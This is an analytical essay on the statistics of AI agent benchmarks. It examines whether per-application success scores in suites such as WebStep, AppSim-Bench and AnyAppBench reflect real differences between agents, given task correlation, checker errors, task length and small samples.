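The three small agents are within three points of each other overall, but on shopping Fara passed 68 of 180 tasks and GUI-Owl passed 23, a gap of 25 points. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 4.4 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 16 to 34 points. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large, even as the largest of the 30 possible gaps between two small agents on one site.

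But the tasks are not independent. All 180 shopping tasks come from six templates, with 30 tasks each, and an agent that cannot handle a template may fail most of the tasks built from it. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. If ρ is 0.1, the standard error doubles to 8.7 points. If ρ is 0.3, it rises to 13.7 points, more than half the gap. Chung and colleagues don't break results down by template, so ρ is unknown. If results within each template were perfectly correlated, the 180 tasks would amount to six observations, and one agent or the other would win all six by chance about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). The gap is probably real for tasks like these, but it is weaker evidence about shopping in general.

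The scoring rule also affects the comparison. An agent passes if it reaches the right item with enough information to act, even if it never takes the final step, such as placing the order. Chung and colleagues adopted this rule because some agents, including Fara, consistently stop before that step. They also report how often a run ended with the required final action. On that measure, Fara's lead over GUI-Owl on shopping shrinks to 12 points (35% to 23%) and GUI-Owl leads on mail by 67% to 39%, so the better agent still depends on the site. On accommodation, Fara loses its lead. It scores 31% under the pass rule, but only 6% of its runs ended with the final action, compared with 15% of GUI-Owl's.

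The two strongest agents show a milder version of the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 2.7 points overall, but it leads by 12.8 points on housing and trails by 6.7 on the job network.

WebArena-Pro provides a more current comparison, with far fewer tasks in each group. Kerboua and colleagues report success by domain, and their percentages convert to these counts for the two agents that tied at 62.3%:

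| Domain | Tasks | GPT 6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 53 | 32 (60.4%) | 32 (60.4%) |
| Communication | 44 | 36 (81.8%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Analytics | 16 | 10 (62.5%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Business operations | 63 | 31 (49.2%) | 36 (57.1%) |
| Design and media | 98 | 63 (64.3%) | 64 (65.3%) |
| Travel | 26 | 15 (57.7%) | 13 (50.0%) |
| **Total** | **300** | **187 (62.3%)** | **187 (62.3%)** |

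GPT 6.1 Sol's nine-point lead on communication is a gap of four tasks. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the agents' results differed on only four tasks and GPT 6.1 Sol passed all of them. Even then, two equally good agents would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, one time in eight. Under the same assumption, a split like Claude Opus 5.5's five-task lead on business operations would occur one time in 16. These results give no good reason to choose either agent for a particular domain, such as messages and email.

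The difficulty differences in WebArena-Pro are much clearer. Communication was the easiest domain for all five coding-agent setups, including these two. Difficulty also varies widely within domains, so a domain score can hide differences between apps, just as a suite average does. In design and media, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 11 of 35 audio and video tasks on the music application and 34 of 44 on the video application. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B also did much worse on the music application.

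ClawBench, which tests agents on live sites, shows more changes of leader. Its software blocks the last request of each task, so the agent can go through a real checkout without buying anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score of eight models, at 33.3%, but it did not lead in every category:

| Category | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed | Best result among the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
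| Daily life | 52 | 23 | 16 (GLM-5) |
| Work | 21 | 4 | 8 (GLM-5) |
| Software development | 18 | 2 | 5 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Social | 18 | 7 | 4 (Qwen 3.5) |
| Academic | 14 | 7 | 4 (three models) |
| Travel | 13 | 3 | 4 (Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Pets | 11 | 2 | 2 (three models) |
| Finance | 6 | 3 | 3 (Qwen 3.5) |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents do not transfer uniformly across everyday domains. That may be true, but in the three categories where another model leads, the margins are four tasks, three tasks and one task. The grading adds uncertainty because a language model judges each run, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.4. At those rates, one to three of a model's 21 verdicts on work tasks would differ from a human's. ClawBench also has about one task per site, so it cannot provide scores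 for individual applications.

Of the three benchmarks, only WebStep has enough tasks per site to support the second premise, and its clearest evidence concerns small models.

### Whether the gaps last

Repeating the same tasks tests whether a model behaves consistently, which is only one sense in which a gap can be stable. Chung and colleagues report low variance between repeated runs of their two commercial agents but give no figures. Kerboua and colleagues say repeated runs would strengthen their conclusions. On ClawBench, the cost of live testing limited repeats.

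Consistent results on the same tasks would still not show that a gap holds for new ones. To find out, testers would have to write new tasks for the same app, preferably from new templates, and check whether the same model leads. None of these benchmarks reports such a test.

Gaps between application scores seem to depend heavily on test conditions. In WebArena-Pro, moving Gemini 3.1 Pro from a generic browser harness to OpenCode raised its score by 39 percentage points on communication (from 12 to 29 of 44 tasks), but by only eight on travel and six on analytics. The travel and analytics domains are small, so part of the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that a better harness raises scores equally in every domain. A model's score on an application in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to its score in another.

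Shopping results also vary between benchmarks. In WebStep's simulated shop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83% and GPT-5.4 scored 79%. On ClawBench's shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed ten of 16 and GPT-5.4 passed one. The harnesses differed, and live shops have obstacles that WebStep leaves out, such as systems that block automated visitors. GPT-5.4 also tended to quit early on ClawBench. Evidently, a single shopping test can't establish how well a model shops in general.

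### How much the average predicts

When agents differ greatly in strength, the suite average is a good guide to which will score higher on a given application. On all ten WebStep sites, the two strongest agents beat the three small ones. The average is less reliable when agents are closer in strength. Qwen3.5, for example, leads UI-TARS by 21 points overall but trails it by 10 on mail.

Critics of detailed breakdowns also argue more generally that a few numbers per model may be enough to predict the rest, because scores rise and fall together across many models and benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then hid some of the scores and tried to recover them from the others.

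Their method resembles the formula for difficulty and interaction. It predicts a score by adding an overall level, the model's strength, the benchmark's difficulty and an interaction term. It calculates the interaction from only two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark. It converts percentage scores to log-odds to handle crowding near 0% and 100%. With half of a model's scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points. Using more than two numbers for each model and benchmark made predictions worse.

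In groups of models tested on the same benchmarks, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. The main factor is general capability, which is associated with higher scores on all 133 benchmarks. The other separates types of work, with coding and long documents towards one end and web research and competition mathematics towards the other.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found much the same for agents. They ran 16 agents (eight models, each in two harnesses) on 54 benchmarks, and a single factor explained most of the variation. Three well-chosen tasks from each benchmark ranked the agents much as the full benchmark did, with an average correlation of 0.92.

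Two numbers can stand in for 133 benchmarks, but nobody has shown that the method works as well for apps within one suite. If it did, a table of 17 apps might seem excessive. An app with 40 tasks and a true success rate of 50% has a median sampling error of about five points, so a prediction that is typically off by 4.6 points would be as accurate as running the tasks. However, Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary, because running it can show where a model fails. Shi and colleagues also found that some specialised benchmarks, such as one for financial analysis, were hard to predict from the others.

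A bigger problem is that these studies cover models of very different strength. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include everything from a model with one billion parameters to GPT-5.5, and people rarely choose between those. WebStep shows how much the range matters. The spread of its scores, measured by squared distance from the mean, divides as follows:

| Source of the spread | All six agents | Three small agents |
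|---|---|---|
| Strength of the agent | 69.9% | 0.4% |
| Difficulty of the site | 18.0% | 87.1% |
| Interaction and sampling error | 12.1% | 12.5% |

Independent sampling error would account for only one or two percentage points of the last row, although the shared templates probably raise that. If we set site difficulty aside to compare agents, strength explains 85% of the remaining spread among all six, much as the low-dimension argument predicts, but only 3% among the three small agents. The interaction accounts for about the same share of the total spread in both groups, but almost nothing else distinguishes the small agents. The average is therefore least informative for choosing among models with similar averages.

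Other data show a similar effect. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) and Sha and Zhao's *BenchScope* (2026) both measure how many independent dimensions a set of scores contains. They use the formula for a weight-equivalent count, with each factor's share of the variation in place of a weight. Shares of 90% and 10%, for example, give 1.2 dimensions. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* finds that general capability dominates across all models, but that scores within groups of frontier models have between 2.9 and 4.8 dimensions. *BenchScope* covers 4,576 models on a public leaderboard of six benchmarks and finds 1.7 dimensions overall, with about 1.6 among the upper-middle models and 2.7 among the strongest.

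Even when a suite's scores have few dimensions, its winner can change with the weights. When Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks random weights 10,000 times, the top model changed in 38% of trials. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark. They also prove that if two scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, their equal-weight average has a correlation of √((1 + r) ÷ 2) with each. For two nearly redundant benchmarks, with r = 0.96, that is 0.99. For a mathematics and a reasoning benchmark, r was about 0.5 across the full leaderboard, which gives 0.87 and makes the average a good guide to both skills. In a selected group of 188 models, r was −0.64, so the figure fell to 0.42 and the average was a poor guide to either skill.

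### Task-level data and app labels

A further reply to the low-dimension argument is that averages make scores look simpler than they are, but the study cited for this reports the opposite. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites BenchScope as showing that task-level results reveal about five times as many dimensions as aggregate scores. According to Sha and Zhao's own summary of BenchScope, aggregate scores inflate the apparent number of dimensions by up to five times. In their example, BFCL, which tests function calling (choosing and filling in software commands), the second factor explains 26% of the variation between category scores but only 5% at the level of single tasks.

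Other results in BenchScope fit the claim in Messier better. The knowledge test MMLU-Pro has 1.1 dimensions when measured by its 14 subjects and 6.8 when measured by individual questions. The public leaderboard has 1.7 dimensions when measured by six scores and 4.5 when measured by 43 finer ones, though the 4.5 comes from a smaller set of models. There is no general factor of five in either direction.

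The task-level figures are also upper limits, because pass-or-fail results make the number of dimensions look larger than it is. The formula gives 29 dimensions for the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, but only about eight stood out from randomly shuffled data, and only two or three appeared again when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves. Krsteski and colleagues cite Yang and Wang's finding that language models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of items. Such disagreements affect application scores only if they cluster by app.

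Sha and Zhao's results give some reason to doubt that they will. BFCL's 20 categories reduce to seven groups, and its simple tasks in Python, Java and JavaScript test largely the same skill. In BigCodeBench, 100 tasks that use a single software library had about as many dimensions as 100 tasks spread over seven libraries (18 and 19). The developers' task labels were a poor guide to how models differed. App names could be an equally poor guide if, for example, two shopping apps require the same skills, or if searching and paying within one app require different ones. Anyone with task-level results can check this by comparing how often pairs of models disagree in the same direction within an app and across apps.

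## Why an agent scores low on an application

Claude Opus 4.7 passed five of the 40 WhatsApp tasks in AppSim-Bench. That score depends on how well the model operates WhatsApp, but also on which tasks the developers wrote for the app and whether the test ran and judged them correctly, so a low score alone cannot establish that the model has trouble with the app.

### Task length and content

Feng and colleagues group the tasks in AppSim-Bench by the number of steps a person needs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59% of the tasks with at most five steps, 54% of those with six to ten, and 28% of those with eleven or more. An agent will therefore tend to score low on an app with long tasks, even if the app's screens are easy to use. The mix of task lengths varies a lot between apps. On Spotify, 30 of the 40 tasks need at most five steps, compared with 10 of the 40 on WhatsApp.

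A rough calculation shows how much of a low score length can explain. Suppose Claude Opus 4.7 had done as well on each app as it did on tasks of the same length across the whole benchmark:

| App | Tasks of at most five steps | Passes expected from task length | Actual passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 30 of 40 | 20 to 23 | 9 |
| WhatsApp | 10 of 40 | 14 to 22 | 5 |

The ranges cover every possible split of the remaining tasks between the two longer groups. At its suite average, the model would pass 20 of 40 tasks. Task length could explain up to six of the 15 passes missing on WhatsApp, but none of the 11 missing on Spotify, where the tasks are shorter than average. Something else makes both apps hard, such as their screens, what the tasks ask for, or a fault in the simulated copies.

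The length and content of an app's tasks can also distort comparisons between models. Gemini 3 Pro passed 45 of the 135 longest tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 38, although Claude Opus 4.7 passed more of the remaining tasks, 242 to 233. An app with mostly long tasks would therefore tend to favour Gemini 3 Pro, even if both models handled its interface equally well. Similarly, GPT-5.5 passed 26 of the 45 tasks that involve arithmetic and Gemini 3 Pro passed 19, so a shopping app with many totals to add up might favour GPT-5.5. These gaps are small enough for chance to play a part, but they show how a difference between tasks could be mistaken for a difference between apps.

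### The same goal in different apps

Testers can separate the effect of the interface from that of the tasks by keeping the goal fixed and changing the app. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called AnyAppBench. It builds on AndroidWorld, an older benchmark that tests each goal in a single app. AnyAppBench has ten task templates for each of ten kinds of app, such as calendars, contacts and file managers. Pairing each template with every app of its kind gives 520 pairs across 52 apps, of which 11 come from AndroidWorld and 41 are new.

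A template fixes the instruction, the starting state, the condition for success and the maximum number of steps. If the instruction is to set an alarm for 6:00 PM, every clock app must end up with an active alarm at that time. Apps store alarms differently, so each pair of template and app has its own checking program. The researchers kept a pair only if a person could complete the task with the six actions agents can use: tapping, long-pressing, swiping, typing, pressing a key and waiting. They chose the apps before testing any agent, so they could not favour apps on which agents fail.

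They summarise the results with two measures. With sₐ as an agent's score on app a and s̄ as an app-weighted average, these are:

- gap = s̄(new apps) − s̄(original apps)
- spread = √(Σ(sₐ − s̄(new apps))² ÷ N), where the sum covers the N new apps

A negative gap means that the agent did worse on the new apps. The spread is the standard deviation of its scores on them.

Eleven agents averaged 38.7% on the original apps and 27.3% on the new ones, a drop of 11.4 points (confidence interval 9.1 to 14.1). Two more agents, which combine a large planning model with a second model that locates buttons, also did worse on the new apps. In one task, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact for Jack White and mark it as a favourite. It succeeded in Google Contacts, but in Right Contact it entered the name and number and did not finish saving the contact and marking it.

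The origin of the templates does not explain the gap. Across all 13 agents, scores fell by 13.3 points on templates taken from AndroidWorld, which developers had used to tune several of the agents, and by 13.8 points on newly written templates.

The size of the gap is less certain than its interval suggests, because the average for the original apps covers only 11 apps. Two of the paper's tables list different clock apps as the original. Based on the published scores of all 13 agents, the drop would be about 15 points if the original is Google Clock and about 10 if it is the app named Clock.

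The cause of the gap is also uncertain. The results support Tran and colleagues' conclusion that a high AndroidWorld score does not show that an agent has mastered a task, but they do not establish that the new apps are hard because they are unfamiliar. The original apps may be easier to use, and nobody outside the companies that built the models knows which apps were in the training data. Some apps also need more taps for the same goal, which leaves an agent less room for error under a fixed step limit.

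The results vary a great deal by kind of app. These are averages over all 13 agents:

| Kind of app | Original app | Highest-scoring new app | Lowest-scoring new app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | Simple SMS Messenger, 74% | Messages, 71% | QUIK SMS, 59% |
| Contacts | Google Contacts, 70% | Simple Contacts Pro SE, 49% | Connect You, 14% |
| File managers | Material Files, 48% | Fossify File Manager, 57% | Total Commander, 32% |
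| Maps | OsmAnd, 33% | Organic Maps, 38% | CoMaps, 34% |
| Calendars | Simple Calendar Pro, 32% | Fossify Calendar, 37% | Calendar, 11% |

On the same ten goals, the success rate is 70% in one contacts app and 14% in another. The choice of app matters much less for messaging, and success rates are slightly higher in both new map apps than in the original.

The spread for a single agent is typically between 20 and 37 points, which Tran and colleagues take as a sign that the losses are uneven across apps. But the measure covers all 41 new apps, so it also includes differences between kinds of task. When the scores of the 13 agents are averaged, roughly three-quarters of the variance between new apps is between the ten categories and a quarter is between apps of the same kind, so the kind of task apparently mattered more than the particular app. Small samples also inflate the spread. The notes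 category, for example, has only one newly written template, so an app's score on that part of the test is based on three runs.

### A test of whether planning is the problem

An agent may fail in a new app because it does not know what steps the goal requires or because it cannot find where to carry them out. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task from the instruction, without seeing the app. For setting an alarm, the sub-goals might be to open the alarms, add a new one, set the time and save it. Five agents running on smaller models then attempted the tasks with and without the list, which gave 5,165 matched pairs of runs.

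| Kinds of app | Success without list | Success with list | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages, files, maps, contacts, clocks | 37.8% | 40.9% | 265 | 193 |
| To-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars | 18.3% | 14.8% | 137 | 238 |

The lists raised success by 3.2 points in five categories and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. In total, 402 failures became passes and 431 passes became failures, so the lists did not help overall. In the five categories where they helped, they helped more on the original apps, and the difference between original and new apps grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points. The interval for that change runs from −4.4 to +13.1 points, so the lists may instead have narrowed the difference.

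Tran and colleagues reason that sub-goals specify what an agent should do but not where to find each control in an unfamiliar interface. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Some of the lists may have been incomplete or wrong, in which case a failure with the list is weak evidence of what the agent lacked. Much of the harm in the second group of categories also came from one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which lost 10.7 points, while none of the other four changed significantly. A more direct test would be to tell the agent where the controls are in each app. If the gap then closed, the problem would probably be finding the controls.

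### The same app with a different appearance

Switching to another app changes the layout, wording and number of steps all at once. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes, using six simple apps they built, including a messenger, a calendar and a shop, whose appearance and contents testers can edit in a settings file. Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. These were the default, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read font, a German translation, and versions with long, misleading or adversarial text. The study included more than 10,000 runs.

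Ullrich and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet's success at sending a message ranged from 75% to 20% depending on the version of the app. But their detailed results are for forwarding a message, where the model succeeded 20% of the time with the dark theme, 22% in the default version, 75% in German and 100% with long descriptions. Chance probably accounts for some of this variation. The model's results varied more on forwarding than on any other task, and each version was probably run only a few times, since the results include values such as 22.22% and 33.33%.

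Averaged over all tasks, the strongest agents' scores varied much less. Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 69% and 82%, and GPT-4o between 78% and 84%. Smaller models varied more. Kimi-VL's average ranged from 4% to 63%, but this excludes tasks that the model never passed in any version. With those tasks included, the range is 2% to 29%, still a large relative difference for the same tasks in the same apps.

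The harness can determine whether a change in appearance matters. UI-TARS, which works from screenshots alone, dropped from 41% in the default version to 5% with the dark theme. In a separate test at several screen resolutions, it scored 6% with the dark theme at 1920 × 1080 pixels but 61% at 1280 × 720, close to its default score of 63% at that resolution. Its apparent weakness with dark themes therefore depended on the resolution. GPT-4o added items to the to-do list every time in all ten versions tested when it received a structured text description of the page along with the screenshot, but failed every time with the screenshot alone. An update to the harness or the app could therefore change an application score.

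### Faults in the test

An agent can score low on an app mainly because the site obstructs automated visitors, rather than because of the agent's ability or the app's design. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent of the same name, from the company H, passed 97.1% of 590 tasks across 15 sites on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. The agent did well on nearly every site. The exception was Cambridge Dictionary, where CAPTCHAs and other anti-bot defences interfered.

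Surfer 2's low score on the dictionary site evidently came from the site blocking it, not from an inability to use a dictionary. With up to ten attempts per task, it passed every task in the benchmark, including those on that site. The low score is still useful to a customer, who may run into the same defences, but it is not a reason to expect that a different model would do better.

Other differences between sites are harder to interpret. On WebArena, an older benchmark with self-hosted websites, Surfer 2 passed 77% of the tasks on a Reddit-style forum and 58% of those on shopping sites. The agent may find shopping sites harder to use, the shopping tasks may be more demanding, or the program that checks the answers may reject correct ones more often on those tasks.

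Checking errors are common enough to take seriously. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures:

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Valid solution rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (self-hosted websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
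| VisualWebArena (visual web tasks) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open-web research) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **150** | **16** | **7** | **5** |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In one WebArena run, the checker rejected an agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

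These rates are approximate. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on who did the labelling. The samples for each benchmark are also small, so finding no errors in 24 WorkArena failures is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. Dong and colleagues did not review any recorded passes, so they cannot say how much wrong passes offset wrong failures.

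A checker that rejects valid solutions lowers an agent's score on an application. If the recorded score is s and a share f of the recorded failures were valid solutions, the true score is s + f(1 − s), ignoring wrong passes. Suppose an agent succeeds at 53% of the tasks on each of two apps. If one app's checker makes no errors and 22% of the recorded failures on the other are wrong, roughly the rate found for WebArena, the agent will score 53% on the first app and 40% on the second. The correction grows as the recorded score falls, so a review could raise the lowest scores in a table the most. Reviewers found no errors in AppSim-Bench's checks, so wrongly rejected solutions probably don't explain the low WhatsApp and Spotify scores.

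### Different skills on the same site

Even an accurate application score averages several abilities. WebStep shows some of them separately because its simulated sites log what each action accomplishes. Chung and colleagues sort these actions into five skills: searching, filtering, navigating between pages, inspecting an item's own page, and committing (taking the final action, such as placing an order). For each task, they find a shortest valid route and record whether the agent used each skill on that route at least once.

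Claude's and OpenAI's agents have almost the same success rate on the question-and-answer site. Claude's agent used navigation 30 points more often than OpenAI's when the route required it, but used inspection 6.7 points less often when the route required that. Chung and colleagues suggest that more training examples of inspection would help Claude's agent. On the housing site, OpenAI's agent trails overall; it was stronger on navigation but weaker on filtering.

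These figures measure whether an agent used a skill, not how well it used it. An agent that opens the wrong item still gets credit for inspection, and one that takes a different valid route may lose credit for a skill it did not need. The researchers did not measure success at each skill because an unfinished attempt often leaves nothing in the log that identifies it. A search, for example, is logged only after the agent submits it. The 6.7-point difference is also weak evidence because it amounts to at most 12 of the site's 180 tasks.

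Another breakdown of the same logs, into exploration and execution, is more closely tied to the outcome. Chung and colleagues count exploration as successful if the last item the agent opened before its first final action was the right one. Execution is the success rate among runs where exploration succeeded, so multiplying the two rates gives approximately the overall success rate. UI-TARS and GUI-Owl have similar overall scores, but UI-TARS found the right item more often (49% to 43%), and GUI-Owl was better at finishing the task after finding it (79% to 74%). All six agents failed more tasks while looking for the item than afterwards.

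### Reporting by skill or task length instead

Because an application score combines so many factors, a benchmark could report results by skill or task length instead. The groups would be larger. AppSim-Bench has between 135 and 282 tasks in each length group, but only 16 to 40 per app. Developers can also act more easily on a finding that an agent neglects filters than on a low score for a housing site. Results by task difficulty could help someone decide what to delegate in apps that the benchmark does not cover. On AndroidWorld, for example, Surfer 2 passed 98% of the easy tasks, 86% of the medium ones and 53% of the hard ones.

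Scores grouped by task length or skill cannot replace application scores for someone who relies on a particular app. A person who keeps contacts in Connect You needs to know that agents usually fail there, and the grouped scores would not show this because the same goals are much easier in Google Contacts.

An application's score covers tasks of different lengths, and the mix of apps also differs between long and short tasks. WhatsApp supplies 11% of the AppSim-Bench tasks that take more than five steps but only 4% of the shorter ones, so some of the apparent effect of length may be due to WhatsApp.

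Skills and causes of failure are harder to label than apps. WebStep can identify skills from its logs only because its developers built the sites for that purpose. On ordinary apps, researchers often use a language model to label the cause of each failure, but the labels are unreliable. In AnyAppBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen model each assigned one of six causes to the same 4,525 failures, and their labels matched on only 26% of them. Gemini's labels were mostly planning errors, while Qwen's were mostly trouble finding the right control or carrying out the action.

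The best compromise is probably to keep the application scores, publish each task's length with its result, and compare each app's score with what its task lengths would predict, as in the calculation for Spotify and WhatsApp. A full table of results by app and length would have too few tasks per cell, since WhatsApp has only ten short tasks. If a score is still unexpectedly low after this adjustment, someone should review the failed runs with screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their material, one of the two language models detected 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.

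## How many tasks a per-application comparison needs

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 16 WeChat tasks in AppSim-Bench, but it might have passed 8 or 14 if the tasks had been different ones of the same kind. This sampling error is modest for the suite average over 557 tasks but large for a score on one app, and it could account for most of the per-app gaps between the benchmark's four leading models.

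The error matters only to someone who wants to generalise beyond the tested tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of tasks (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider range of tasks that the set represents (generalized accuracy). On the 16 WeChat tasks themselves, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.5 by 13 to 7, and that result needs no statistical test. But a customer will send the agent new requests, so generalized accuracy is usually more useful.

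### The error in one score

Let p be the probability that an agent passes a randomly chosen task for an app. A single result X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Because X² = X, its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The average of n independent results has a variance n times smaller, and the square root of that variance is the standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In about 95% of tests, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. When p is near 50%, this margin is 4.2 percentage points for 557 tasks, 15.5 for 40 and 24.5 for 16. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

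*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) popularized this formula and several of the methods below among AI researchers. The formula relies on a normal approximation that suits large benchmarks but can fail on small ones. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed none of the 16 WeChat tasks, so the formula gives its score a standard error of zero, as if the model could never pass a WeChat task.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every value of p within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the score. The interval runs from 0% to 19% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on WeChat, and from 44% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.7's 11 passes.

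Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results with known true scores. The normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer tasks. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones performed well at every sample size. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that the bootstrap made intervals too narrow in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 tasks. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks, and WeChat has one more than that minimum.

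### The error in a gap between two models

The gap between two scores has a larger error than either score, because the errors in both contribute to it. If the two sets of results are independent, their variances add, so when both scores are near 50% and each comes from n tasks, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.5 ÷ n).

A test at the usual 5% level declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting the true gap δ equal to 2.80 × √(0.5 ÷ n) and solving for n gives

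n = 2.80² × 0.5 ÷ δ²

For a gap of 10 points, δ is 0.1 and n is about 390 tasks per app. The table shows the smallest gap detectable with 80% power for other numbers of tasks. The last column assumes that the two models took the same tasks and that their results correlate at 0.4.

| Tasks per app | 95% margin for one score | Detectable gap, unpaired | Detectable gap, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 points | 50 points | 38 points |
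| 30 | 18 | 36 | 28 |
| 40 | 15 | 31 | 24 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 200 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| 390 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 557 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

These figures are approximate, especially in the first rows, but they show why AppSim-Bench cannot settle most per-app comparisons. On an app with 40 tasks, an unpaired test would detect a true 10-point gap only about 15% of the time.

Low power also inflates the gaps that do reach significance. With 40 tasks, a measured gap must be at least 22 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction is more than twice that size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing coding agents, cites Card and colleagues' 2020 work on underpowered language tests for the same effect.

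A test with 390 tasks for each of 17 apps would need 6,630 tasks, about 12 times as many as AppSim-Bench. Running them might be affordable. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $0.92 per task for agents on Online Mind2Web, and at that price testing one agent on the full set would cost about $6,100 instead of about $510. Writing and checking the extra tasks would probably be a greater obstacle.

Large gaps show up in small samples, so some comparisons don't need hundreds of tasks. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, has 65 tasks, and each agent configuration attempts every task five times. For 45 of the 55 pairs of configurations, the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. Those intervals come from a bootstrap, so they may be somewhat narrow, but 65 tasks are evidently enough to separate agents of clearly different strength. WebStep has 180 tasks per site and can detect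 gaps of about 15 points if its tasks are independent.

### Pairing results on the same tasks

Two models in AppSim-Bench attempt the same tasks, and some tasks are hard for both. A paired analysis uses this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task. The shared difficulty cancels out, and the standard error of the gap becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. If the models have equal standard errors, the number of tasks needed falls by a fraction r, so a correlation of 0.4 would reduce 390 tasks to about 235. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, because it requires no new runs.

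McNemar's test is the usual paired test for pass-or-fail results. It uses only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. If the models are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either model. In the exact version of the test, six such tasks that all favour the same model give a p-value of 2 × ½⁶, or about 0.03. Five give 0.06, so the test needs at least six to reach the 5% level.

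Two of the most striking gaps among the AppSim-Bench leaders show what pairing can add. On WeChat, Gemini 3 Pro passed 13 of 16 tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 7. On Bilibili, GPT-5.5 passed 27 of 30 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 19. An unpaired comparison can use Fisher's exact test. For WeChat, the test calculates how often randomly distributing the 20 passes among the 32 runs would split them at least as unevenly between the two models.

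Feng and colleagues' tables show how many tasks each model passed on an app but not which ones, though the totals limit the possibilities. Gemini 3 Pro failed only three WeChat tasks, so GPT-5.5 can have beaten it on at most three. The tasks that only one of the two models passed must therefore have split 6–0, 7–1, 8–2 or 9–3 in Gemini's favor. On Bilibili, the split must have been between 8–0 and 11–3.

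| Comparison | Passes | Fisher's test (unpaired) | McNemar's exact test (paired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat: Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 | 13 and 7 of 16 | p = 0.07 | p between 0.03 and 0.15 |
| Bilibili: GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 and 19 of 30 | p = 0.03 | p between 0.008 and 0.06 |

Both exact tests tend to give p-values that are too high in small samples. Arawjo recommends a "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives p-values of 0.02 to 0.09 for WeChat and 0.004 to 0.04 for Bilibili. Taken alone, the Bilibili gap would be fairly good evidence of a real difference, and the WeChat gap might be too, depending on the results for individual tasks.

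### Correcting for 102 comparisons

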